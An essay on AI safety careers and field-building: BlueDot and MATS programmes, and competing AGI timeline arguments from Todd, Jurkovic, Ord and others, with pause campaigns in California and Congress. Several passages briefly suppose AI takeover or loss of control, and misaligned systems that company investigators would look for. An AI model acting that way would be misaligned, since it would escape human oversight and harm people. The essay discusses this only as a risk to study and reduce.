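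The plan has five layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining systems that have them, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting the economy and institutions to AGI. BlueDot reasoned that nobody knows which layers will work, so the field needs treaty negotiators, auditors, crisis responders and economists as well as researchers. *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an Into AI Safety podcast interview with a BlueDot staff member, lists the main dangers as weaker human oversight in settings such as war, terrorism with biological weapons, and the concentration of wealth and power.

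BlueDot had planned new courses six months before o3, so it would probably have expanded without o3, but the model seems to have changed the courses' purpose. The ideas listed in 2024 were separate specialist subjects, such as cybersecurity for AI companies and pandemic policy. In 2025 BlueDot organised its courses around the arrival of AGI and put a general strategy course near the beginning.

### The AGI Strategy course

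BlueDot Impact launched its AGI Strategy course in the second half of 2025 and recommends that most people take it first. The course takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. Each day or week, students read and write for three hours, then join a two-hour online discussion with about eight others and a facilitator. On its *AGI Strategy* page, BlueDot describes three intended audiences: experts who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance roles who want the wider picture first, and newcomers prepared to make big changes.

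The course is free but selective. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, staff were rejecting more than half of applicants in April 2026. Anyone can read the materials online, so successful applicants mainly gain a community of several thousand people, along with grants and individual advice.

The current syllabus of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course has five units. In the first, "The Race to AGI", students consider what is at stake, what future they want, and the problems of competition and coordination. The second covers what drives AI progress, what increasingly capable systems can do, and how progress could speed up. In an earlier version of the course, this unit took almost three hours, with more than an hour on the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems accelerate their own improvement. Students on the five-day version therefore meet the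 main argument for short timelines on the second day.

In the third unit, students examine loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and then bring the arguments together. The earlier version let them choose from power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure, but did not include loss of control as a separate option.

BlueDot also changed the fourth unit, which was first called "Defence in Depth" and covered three layers of safeguards. It is now called "Strategies for the AGI Transition" and covers the technical challenge, the pacing of AI development, alternative strategies and objections, after which students form their own assessment. In the fifth unit, "Start Contributing", students choose a focus, study one area in depth and make a plan. The unit ends with further courses and programmes to apply for.

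The units begin with a reason for urgency, then move to a danger, a strategy, and finally something students could do themselves. A former participant describes the same progression in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, and valued the attention to incentives and institutions as well as technology. The course's 25 hours are close to the "couple of dozen" that Beard recommends before newcomers start testing their skills, and near the bottom of the 20 to 200 hour range in Todd's primer.

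Students have only five days to form an independent view of when AGI will arrive, and the examples they see lean towards early dates, though these are not BlueDot's own forecasts. The course page quotes Dario Amodei's view that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. BlueDot also offers a two-hour introduction, *The Future of AI Course*, in which students learn why very powerful AI could arrive this decade.

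BlueDot Impact has made the first step of its training much shorter, but the full route to technical work is longer than its 2023 courses. After AGI Strategy, people who want to do technical work can take a 30-hour course on technical AI safety and then do a 30-hour project with a mentor. The three together take 85 hours, or about four months at five hours a week.

### From teaching people to placing them

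In 2023, BlueDot taught a subject and then helped its best students look for opportunities. Under the 2025 plan, it began hiring a specialist to run each subject. The specialist is supposed to first work out what is blocking progress, then recruit people who could fix it, train them in a course designed with outside experts, and place them in jobs.

BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes a project from late 2025 in which staff spent three weeks on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, because they thought AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They interviewed more than 50 experts and found fewer than ten people working on the problem full time. They then looked for people who had already built companies, in preference to junior candidates. BlueDot had also launched a $1 million fund alongside its AGI Strategy course, which 15 founders who had each raised at least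 $1 million had joined.

In the same post, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety and said it believed the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. The field would have to more than double every year to get there, and it has grown far more slowly. In October 2026, BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, wrote on its blog that roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people were working full time to make AI go well.

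The deadline of 2030 suggests that staff were planning for AGI around then, but what BlueDot could do about it depended largely on money. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and has now raised $71 million in total. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects. Its staff has grown from five in late 2025 to 20, and it plans to have 50 within a year. At its 2023 size, BlueDot could not have offered grants on that scale, whatever its staff believed about AGI.

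The extra money also pays for full-time programmes. In BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a four-day experiment in Berkeley, 24 participants read about AI risk, debated assigned positions and drafted memos about their careers. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists a fellowship in San Francisco that covers flights, housing and food. BlueDot Impact promises fellows "years of AI safety context" in eight weeks. It also offers a trial week for people who might found an organisation, with up to $200,000 in funding.

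| BlueDot programme | Date | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, governance and pandemics courses | 2023 | About 5 hours a week for 2 to 3 months |
| Courses with a project phase | Mid-2024 | 8 weeks of study, then a 4-week project |
| Intro to Transformative AI | Late 2024 | 3 hours a day for 5 days |
| AGI Strategy | From 2025 | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks |
| Context Week | August to September 2026 | 4 days, residential |
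| Deep Field Fellowship | February to March 2027 | 8 weeks, full time and in person |

BlueDot has thus added both long and short programmes. The newer formats are all intensive, so a person who sets other work aside can finish one within days or weeks. This suits people with short timelines, as well as anyone who is ready to change jobs and has the time. BlueDot can now cover much of the cost.

### Starting from a problem

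BlueDot's advice to individuals has changed too. *Working in technical AI Safety*, an older guide on its AI Safety Fundamentals course site, listed opportunities, recommended the 80,000 Hours job board, and encouraged readers to apply whether or not they had taken a course. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* now advises people to look first for problems they would like to solve, rather than for vacancies, and then to choose one and start. The title of Li-Lian Ang's post of 11 November 2026, "Don't just get a job, solve the problem", makes the same point.

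The argument for this advice is that vacancies cover only work that existing organisations have thought of and found money for. Few employers will advertise jobs on protective equipment if fewer than ten people work on the problem. Ngo made a similar point in 2023, when he urged readers to create their own openings. The argument depends on a young field having many gaps, and would apply even if AGI were decades away.

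Short timelines could count for or against this advice. If nobody works on a problem before AGI arrives, it will stay unsolved, which is a reason to look beyond the job board. But a new project needs money, colleagues and time to find its direction, while someone who joins an established team can be useful sooner. BlueDot's grants make money less of an obstacle, and BlueDot may find this advice easier to give now that it can pay people to follow it.

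Beginners still need to know what employers want. A post in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) reports that more than ten AI safety organisations most needed people who could "hit the ground running". Beard tells newcomers to read job advertisements early for the same reason. Newcomers can do this and still choose a problem first, then use the advertisements to find out which skills it requires.

### How the MATS fellowship works and how it grew

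MATS recruited its first participants from the Cambridge course that became BlueDot. Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS, was one of the five people in its pilot. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that they spent about six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. Kidd had a doctorate in physics and had run a university EA group. He gave the organisers some recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round.

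MATS (2026) describes a much larger programme in its guide for summer 2026 applicants. The main phase lasts 12 weeks and takes place in Berkeley, London or remotely. Most fellows do an independent project, which they define with their mentor in the first few weeks. A research manager employed by MATS checks on progress, helps when a project stalls, and can coach fellows on careers or publication. In past rounds, fellows wrote a research plan and later presented a poster to people from the field.

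Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the earlier work, and about 75% of fellows continue. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for around 60% of the time people spend in the programme, which is consistent with everyone who continues staying for six months. If they all stayed for twelve, the share would be about three-quarters.

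A fellow who applied in January 2026 and takes the longest extension will finish around August 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher. Fellows spend the added months doing research, so the extension delays their work less than a longer course would, though an organisation that designed its programme around the shortest timelines might have been expected to shorten it. Fellows also get some of the benefits of a doctorate, such as a supervisor and a publication record, in much less time.

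MATS shortened its application form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish in one or two hours, though it doesn't connect the change with AGI timelines. The rest of the process still takes months. From late January to March, promising applicants go through reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on the mentors they choose, and they receive decisions by early April. MATS says that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. In *The Cognitive Revolution's Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd from around the start of 2026, the host, Nathan Labenz, says that in practice applicants need some tangible research to show.

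The subjects have become broader. Mentors come from AI companies and from research and policy organisations such as METR, RAND, GovAI and the AI Futures Project. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, also leads a group, and offers in *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* to help fellows found a company or launch a project that brings more people into the field. Fellows on the company track would leave with an initial strategy for recruiting co-founders and raising money.

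Better AI models account for some of the change in subjects. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the first cohorts had less direction than later ones, and that safety research got going properly after ChatGPT. Researchers could not learn much about how one AI might supervise another, or expose its errors in a debate, until models were good enough to do those things. Employers also had some influence. Partly because of a survey of employers, Kidd thinks the field most neglects "amplifiers", people with technical knowledge who are good at managing others.

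Funding explains much of the growth, and here timelines had an indirect effect. MATS's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted experts before funding research. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS set out to reproduce those decisions by having a committee of the same experts choose its mentors. The funder liked the results and gave more. The interviewer, Jacob Haimes, worried that this let a donor decide what people would study. Kidd replied that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting the funder.

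Kidd also recalled a more sceptical period, before the funding arrived and before funders and others came to see AGI as near. If he is right, short timelines helped MATS grow by persuading its donors, even though MATS never announced a change of strategy. Funding and forecasts are therefore not fully separate explanations for the changes at MATS, and probably not for those at BlueDot either.

### Kidd's timelines and the MATS portfolio

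Kidd avoids strong opinions about when AGI will arrive, and MATS relies on prediction markets and groups of forecasters for its estimates. He compares MATS to an index fund because it supports many theories of change (accounts of how work is supposed to lead to a good outcome) instead of trying to pick the best one.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd took 2033, from a Metaculus question on AGI, as the middle estimate to prepare for. He thought the most informative part of the question's definition of AGI was a two-hour test in which judges try to tell an AI from a person. He would not have bet against 2030, another forecaster's average of estimates from several sites, and he also cited a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. Forecasts shortened soon afterwards, in 2026, so a programme that follows them would presumably plan for earlier dates now.

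Kidd said people should worry most about the years before 2033, because an early arrival of AGI would leave less time for research and policy and might coincide with a change of government in the United States. He guessed that MATS's mentors held similar views, though MATS had not surveyed them.

Labenz asked whether such a programme still had room for research that might take until 2063. Kidd said it had plenty. He explained that much of the field hopes to build what Jan Leike of Anthropic calls an "alignment MVP", the simplest AI system that can speed up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development in general. Large numbers of such systems, working faster than people, might finish decades of technical work in a short time. The further human researchers have developed an idea by then, the easier it would be to hand over to these systems. Slow research could therefore be useful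 even if AGI comes early.

This argument depends on AI systems becoming useful for alignment before they become dangerous. Kidd acknowledged that a strong camp thinks this is impossible. He pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence that a system can be useful without being dangerous, at least in software engineering. But critics who think alignment mainly requires good judgement about which ideas to pursue would say that AI's judgement was nowhere near good enough. Greenblatt later observed that AI was improving only slowly at such judgement, which partly supports them.

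Kidd's reasoning also doesn't apply to work that AI can't speed up. He had talked to specialists about uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), and they saw no way to achieve it before AGI because it would need human trials as well as enormous intellectual effort. He was happy for people to pursue such ideas as long shots, and MATS keeps a few in its portfolio, but he didn't think anyone should rely on them.

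## The case for entering the field now

Kidd's portfolio has room for people who need years to become useful. Others in AI safety think that anyone who can contribute should start within months, even if they have to cut their preparation short. Their reasons differ. Benjamin Todd thinks AGI is unusually likely in the next few years and less likely after that. Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, thinks people may have less than a year left to slow AI development. An August 2026 EA Forum essay on policy careers predicts that a few brief openings will matter more than decades of steady work.

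### Why the chance of AGI might peak before 2030

Nobody knows how much computing power and research AGI will take, so the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much companies increase both that year. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman making this argument. Shulman observed that the computing power spent on machine learning was growing four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI, and concluded that the chance of AGI per year was much higher than usual.

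A simple calculation shows how the yearly chance of AGI arriving could peak. Suppose someone thinks AGI will need up to ten billion times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as today's AI, and considers each of the ten tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows twelvefold, slightly more than one step. Each year then adds about 11 percentage points to the chance that AGI has arrived, or 54 points over five years. If growth later fell to 1.5-fold a year, each year would add less than 2 points. With twenty steps instead of ten, five fast years would add only 27 points. AGI would then probably arrive after 2030, although the chance per year would still be highest before 2030.

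Todd expects limits on money and researchers to slow growth around 2030, and the limit on money is easier to quantify. Dario Amodei has projected that training a model of the size due around 2028 will cost about $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay from a year's profits. If the cost then tripled every year, a single training run would cost $270 billion three years later.

The argument therefore has three premises: that more computing power and research are enough to produce AGI, that both will grow quickly until about 2030, and that nothing will keep up the pace afterwards. The evidence for fast growth has been good so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his March 2025 forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. All four drivers he had named were still working: larger base models, reinforcement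 learning, longer thinking time and better tools for AI agents. Most of his numerical forecasts had been too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

Some readers of Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, thought he relied too much on company executives, who gain from promising AGI soon. One cited a survey in which AI researchers did not expect even odds of automating all human jobs until 2116. Todd replied that researchers in the same survey gave a 25% chance of AI that could do all tasks better than people by 2032, and that his argument did not depend on the executives. In October 2026, Todd found that the executives had been slightly too optimistic, while researchers and professional forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress.

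It is less clear that the chance falls after 2030. A shortage of researchers matters less if AI does the research, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. If that continues, progress might not slow in 2030, though AGI would then probably arrive earlier. Growth may also not be enough. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* doubts that researchers understand enough yet to build AGI, and treats how much more they need to understand as almost entirely unknown. If the obstacle is a missing idea, the chance depends less on computing power and may not peak at all.

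80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* argues that someone who switches careers now will be working throughout the years when AGI is most likely, while someone who prepares until 2030 will miss them. 80,000 Hours thinks people can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversation, and that those with a quantitative background can reach the technical forefront in under a year. It also thinks people who switch could return to their old careers if AGI did not arrive. It makes exceptions for people who cannot change jobs now, who would be far better at something else, or who doubt the case for working on AI.

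A peak before 2030 is a strong argument against starting a six-year doctorate but a weak one against a year of training. That year would be too long only if the deadline were nearer. Someone who trained through 2027 would still have two years before 2030, and might achieve more in them than an unprepared person would in three.

### Jurkovic's plans for three years and for one

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, December 2024) set out what people should do if AGI was three years away. Jurkovic defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median date for it was the end of 2027. He drew on workshops with around 50 participants, though most of the ideas were his own.

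He expected people to do most AI research until the end of 2026 and AI systems to do most of it from 2027. He thought that by the end of 2028 people would no longer be able to contribute to the technical work. Safety researchers therefore had about two years to learn how to hand research over to AI safely and how to tell when doing so was unsafe. He also wanted AI companies to be able to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and officials to have plans ready in case the government took control of the companies.

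Jurkovic thought that only a few groups would have much influence, chiefly the leaders and safety researchers of AI companies and the US government. He left the AI safety community off the list because outsiders without much money, reputation or expertise would have little leverage. He advised readers to decide which of these groups they wanted to join and what they still needed to get hired. He advised researchers elsewhere to multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company would use the result, so a project half as important as another is still the better choice if a company is three times as likely to use it.

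His advice on preparation was "Speedrun everything." He said that someone planning to spend a year at an unrelated machine-learning company to qualify for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company right away. He thought people should concentrate on work that had to be finished before AGI arrived, since AGI could do the rest. He also told them to look after their health, because they would need to think clearly when progress was fastest.

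One reader asked how anyone could still affect the outcome if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that short timelines might make the problem harder to solve, but each new person would add proportionally more to the total effort.

In February 2026, Jurkovic gave the end of 2029 as his median forecast, two years later than his original one, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected. He no longer endorsed the original dates but thought his recommendations held up, so readers do not need to share his exact date to follow them. On 17 November he returned to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

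His second essay depends much more on the date. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November, Jurkovic (2026) put the median for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during that acceleration, he thinks that in many cases only a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months of the essay could have prevented a catastrophe. That period ends between May and November 2027.

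Jurkovic concluded that most non-technical people in AI safety were working on plans unlikely to produce results in that time. He told them to campaign instead for a pause or a drastic slowdown, in one of three ways. They could try to persuade AI companies to act without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. They could also lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if, within six months, there was an incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

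For technical people outside the companies, he recommended measuring AI progress, how far companies have automated their research, and how they divide their computing power. These measurements would provide the technical basis for a pause. He recommended that others work inside companies as independent investigators looking for evidence of misalignment, and that company staff give them access and time. He still wanted some people to work on alignment, especially that of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrived soon.

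| | December 2024 essay | November 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed date | AGI by the end of 2027 | Superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 |
| Time left to act | About two years before AI does most research | 6 to 12 months |
| Main work recommended | Joining or advising AI companies and government; safe ways to hand research to AI | Campaigning for a pause or slowdown; measuring and investigating AI companies |
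| Work to drop or discount | Gaining credentials first; projects that pay off after AGI | Non-technical projects that need more than a year |

Jurkovic assumed almost the same dates in both essays, and the main difference is that two of the three years had passed by the second. In 2024 he wanted researchers to prepare for AI to take over their work, while in 2026 he gave priority to delaying it. His 2026 list of the most promising approaches no longer included protecting models from theft or planning for government control of the companies. In 2024 he expected the US government to impose something close to nationalisation in late 2026, and it had not done so by the time of the second essay. He also gave outsiders a much larger role in 2026, since anyone can join a campaign.

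Others have used a similarly short window to Jurkovic's. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, though many people remained sceptical. Jurkovic's window is based largely on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and Lifland and colleagues point out that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Jurkovic took this uncertainty into account and still expected superintelligence in less than two years, but the difference between a 1.3-fold and a threefold speed-up could easily move his deadline by more than the six months he allowed.

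### Whether a campaign could succeed in time

The quickest reply to Jurkovic's essay came from Moses (2026), who wanted to take up its advice. Moses was surprised by Jurkovic's figure that only the equivalent of 15 full-time people were working on AI safety legislation in California. Four days after the essay appeared, Moses published *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a survey of the state's laws, and asked for collaborators, funding or a job.

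Moses found that the legislative calendar makes Jurkovic's schedule difficult. California bills usually take effect the following January. A measure that has to work within 6 to 12 months must pass as urgent with a two-thirds vote, go into the budget, or rely on an executive order or emergency powers. Of the three recent laws Moses described, only SB 53, which makes companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, already placed duties on AI developers. The other two concern auditors but don't require companies to hire one.

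Moses gave high priority to safety standards that a model must meet before release. In a comment on the post, a reader, Raemon, objected that the next few models will probably be safe, so such standards would barely delay them. Raemon thought the important thing was to slow down training. If Raemon is right, a campaigner could win a new safety law within a year and still not achieve what Jurkovic wanted.

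Another campaigner, Ben AI Safety (2026), set monthly targets in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, which called on Californians to phone their state legislators 23,552 times by 1 May 2027, starting with 50 calls by 1 December. The total comes from a model of how many messages it takes to pass a law in a state of about 40 million people. The number looks much more exact than any such model could be, and the plan needs the running total to quadruple in each of the first two months. Still, the campaign shows that someone with no experience can start immediately.

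Persuading AI companies to pause would not require waiting for legislation, but at least one chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wanted to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and believed that companies could build it safely. Lifland welcomed Amodei's post as a step in the right direction, but wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

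A company might accept a more limited pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed that one leading company stop its research on making models more capable, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Because the company could define the pause to suit its own teams, this would be much easier to arrange than an agreement between companies. It would give campaigners a more realistic aim for the next year, but would slow AI development very little if no rival joined.

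Congress may also be more open to influence than Jurkovic assumed. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) thought Congress might pass an AI safety bill in its next session even without a large incident. Most of the proposals fell well short of a pause, but few people were paying attention to them, so their wording could still change. Some draft rules would have kept nonprofit evaluators such as METR from becoming licensed auditors. Getting those rules removed would have been useful work achievable within a year, although it would not have delayed superintelligence before Jurkovic's deadline.

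### Policy careers and a few brief openings

The August essay on policy careers argues for moving quickly without a fixed deadline. It first describes an ordinary career that earns about two "impact points" a year for thirty years or more, or 60 points in the first thirty. A six-year doctorate that produced no impact of its own would forgo 12 of those points. It would still raise the total if it made the remaining 24 years more than 25% more productive, which is why long preparation often makes sense.

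The author thinks most of a person's impact in the years before superintelligence may come from a handful of openings, when officials suddenly need ideas and are willing to act. Nobody can reliably predict when these openings will come, and someone who is still studying during the most important one could miss much of their chance to have an impact. The author therefore advises people to do useful policy work now, build relationships with future decision-makers, and stay free to drop other work when an opening appears. The author also recommends running many small experiments and reviewing plans every few months, because an idea that officials ignored in March might interest them in August.

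The essay's main comparison is with March 2020, when years of pandemic planning suddenly mattered. The author observes that the most influential people were not always the epidemiologists with the best credentials, and that some had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. Others had spent years writing the plans that governments then needed, so the comparison supports being close to decisions more clearly than it supports skipping preparation. People also tend to remember the outsiders who were right and forget those who reacted just as quickly and were wrong.

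The other examples are mixed too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy relied mostly on officials and advisers he already had, and a newcomer could have done almost nothing in those two weeks. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. Both cases favour people who were already in place, which is a reason to enter early if AI's critical moments are near. But Bernanke's case also shows that expertise built slowly can be very valuable when a critical moment comes.

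The author tells early-career readers who fear they are too late that people can become top experts in a policy niche within 12 months. AI policy consists of many small problems, some so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a focused person can read almost everything written about some of them in a few months. The author has seen many people do this and thinks they were smart but not geniuses. That timeline is plausible for acquiring the knowledge. Ngo thought in 2023 that a beginner could write something new on such a topic within six months, and Moses needed only days to produce a basic overview of California's laws. But the author does not count the people who tried and failed, so readers cannot tell how common such success is.

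Experts also need to reach people who can use what they know. In 2024, Jurkovic told readers to ask themselves whether important people would think to call them first with a question. Moses had a list of priorities within days but did not know who, if anyone, was writing the legislation. That kind of influence may well take longer to build than knowledge.

Someone new to lobbying can make quick progress in a year if conditions are favourable. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 federal lawmakers since July 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. More than 40 of them now support the group's statement, which became public in June 2026. But Ishual had been a senior safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, so he already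 knew the subject and had credentials that a beginner lacks. Lawmakers' public support for a statement is also still some way from legislation.

The policy essay estimated only about a 10% chance that recursive self-improvement would be possible within a year, and suggested that around four years was more likely. The essay predates METR's report, but this estimate makes its advice more consistent than its urgent tone suggests. Someone who began in August 2026 and needed 12 months to become an expert would be ready in August 2027, which on those odds would very probably be in time. On Jurkovic's schedule, the time to secure a pause might already have run out by then. His advice is therefore most useful to people who already have the skills and contacts to campaign, while the policy essay offers more to newcomers.

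## The case for planning across several possible dates

People should start campaigning now if Jurkovic's schedule is right, but they have time to become experts first if the policy essay's is. Most people have no good way of telling which is right, and informed opinion changes quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI programmer, dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he thought they were disrupting his whole profession. Some advisers think the situation is urgent but that nobody should stake a career on one date. Benjamin Todd is among them, even though his argument about 2030 is one of the main reasons to hurry.

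### Ord's range of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes the fullest case for this approach in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He also posted it on the EA Forum on 18 March. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which for him roughly means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. This is more demanding than many definitions of AGI. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before that point. For example, an alignment method finished after such a system exists would probably come too late.

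His date may therefore fall well after an AI company first automates its research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded on 2 July, Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, with more potential than anyone but without the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He guessed that acquiring these might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. That delay would slow the effect on the economy, but a dangerous AI might not need the same experience.

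Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, five years later than the date Kidd prepares for. Ord gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. He thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape, because well-informed people from different fields still disagree. Someone with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that any of the others understood the matter better.

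The forecasters' own distributions are also wide. In March, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord split this forecast by American presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of AGI before January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast.

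Disagreement alone is weaker evidence for a wide range of dates than Ord suggests. Forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different events or because some have more information, as METR's staff did after examining Anthropic's internal data. Kokotajlo's distribution is better support, since he arrived at a wide range without compromising with sceptics. It also shows that a reader can reject Ord's median and still accept most of his argument.

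In July Ord still gave 2038, partly because AI had improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer. He said an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one by the same method. He also pointed out that nobody knows what task length on METR's measure would correspond to AGI. The acceleration METR reported in November weakens the case for a date as late as 2038, but it is much weaker evidence of how far current methods can go.

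### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord thinks people in AI safety probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. His examples include doctorates, foundational research, new organisations, training promising students, and careers spent rising through government. Such projects usually achieve less than quicker ones over three years, but they can achieve far more over ten.

Ord illustrates the risk of being too late with a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk removes about a fifth of the book's expected value. If the book would otherwise do twice as much good as the best quick project, it is still clearly the better choice.

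A reader with shorter timelines would apply a larger discount. On Kokotajlo's figures, a book begun in March 2026 would probably have arrived too late, so it would have had to be more than twice as valuable as a quick project to be worth writing. Some projects would pass that test. Ord said in July that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that having 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for this. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Neither calculation gives extra weight to work aimed at scenarios where AGI arrives early, when fewer people are working on the problem.

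Ord draws on his own career for examples of long projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord that he hoped to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close, and he still meets people who chose their work after reading it. Because Ord picked these cases knowing how they had turned out, they show how much a long project can achieve but very little about how often one succeeds.

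Longer plans also have to allow for a changed world. By 2035 the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. High unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. Ord therefore advises against relying too much on whoever is in power today, or giving up principles to please them. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news. In July he gave the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless with two years left but might be the most important project with ten.

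People can divide up the work of preparing for different dates. Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it has only a year, and should also start building barriers to divert the lava, but different people can do the two jobs. Ord wants people who can achieve something in AI safety now to carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a senior post over ten years to take it. Some of those taking the long route will regret it if AI arrives first, but Ord points out that a person can feel like a "chump" afterwards and still have made the right decision given the odds.

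Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AGI arrives early, while people who already work on AI safety may be focusing on it too much. He says he can't be sure of the second point, because nobody can easily see everything the field is doing. This makes his advice harder for the field to follow than for MATS, which can choose the mix of projects it supports. No one assigns people across the whole field, so if thousands of readers follow the same urgent advice, the long projects may go undone. Ord's argument therefore applies more strongly to funders and career advisers than to any one reader.

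### Todd's three scenarios

In his May interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd described three ways AI might develop. In the fastest, people at the leading companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. AI then speeds up its own improvement, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, the same thing happens more slowly because they have overlooked some bottlenecks or growth in computing power slows, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop working fairly soon or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

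Todd gave reasons for and against planning around the fastest scenario. That scenario may be the most dangerous because the world would be least prepared, and people who planned for it and were wrong could usually do something else afterwards. But a student who has just started university might not have graduated by 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

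Todd concluded that most people should aim for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while leverage, the difference that one more person's work makes, falls as more people enter the field. The best year to aim for is the one when ability multiplied by leverage is highest, after allowing for the chance that AGI has already arrived, though Todd described it as the point where the lines for ability and leverage cross. A new graduate's ability can grow quickly, so waiting may be worthwhile. A senior official has much less to gain from more experience and can concentrate on the next few years.

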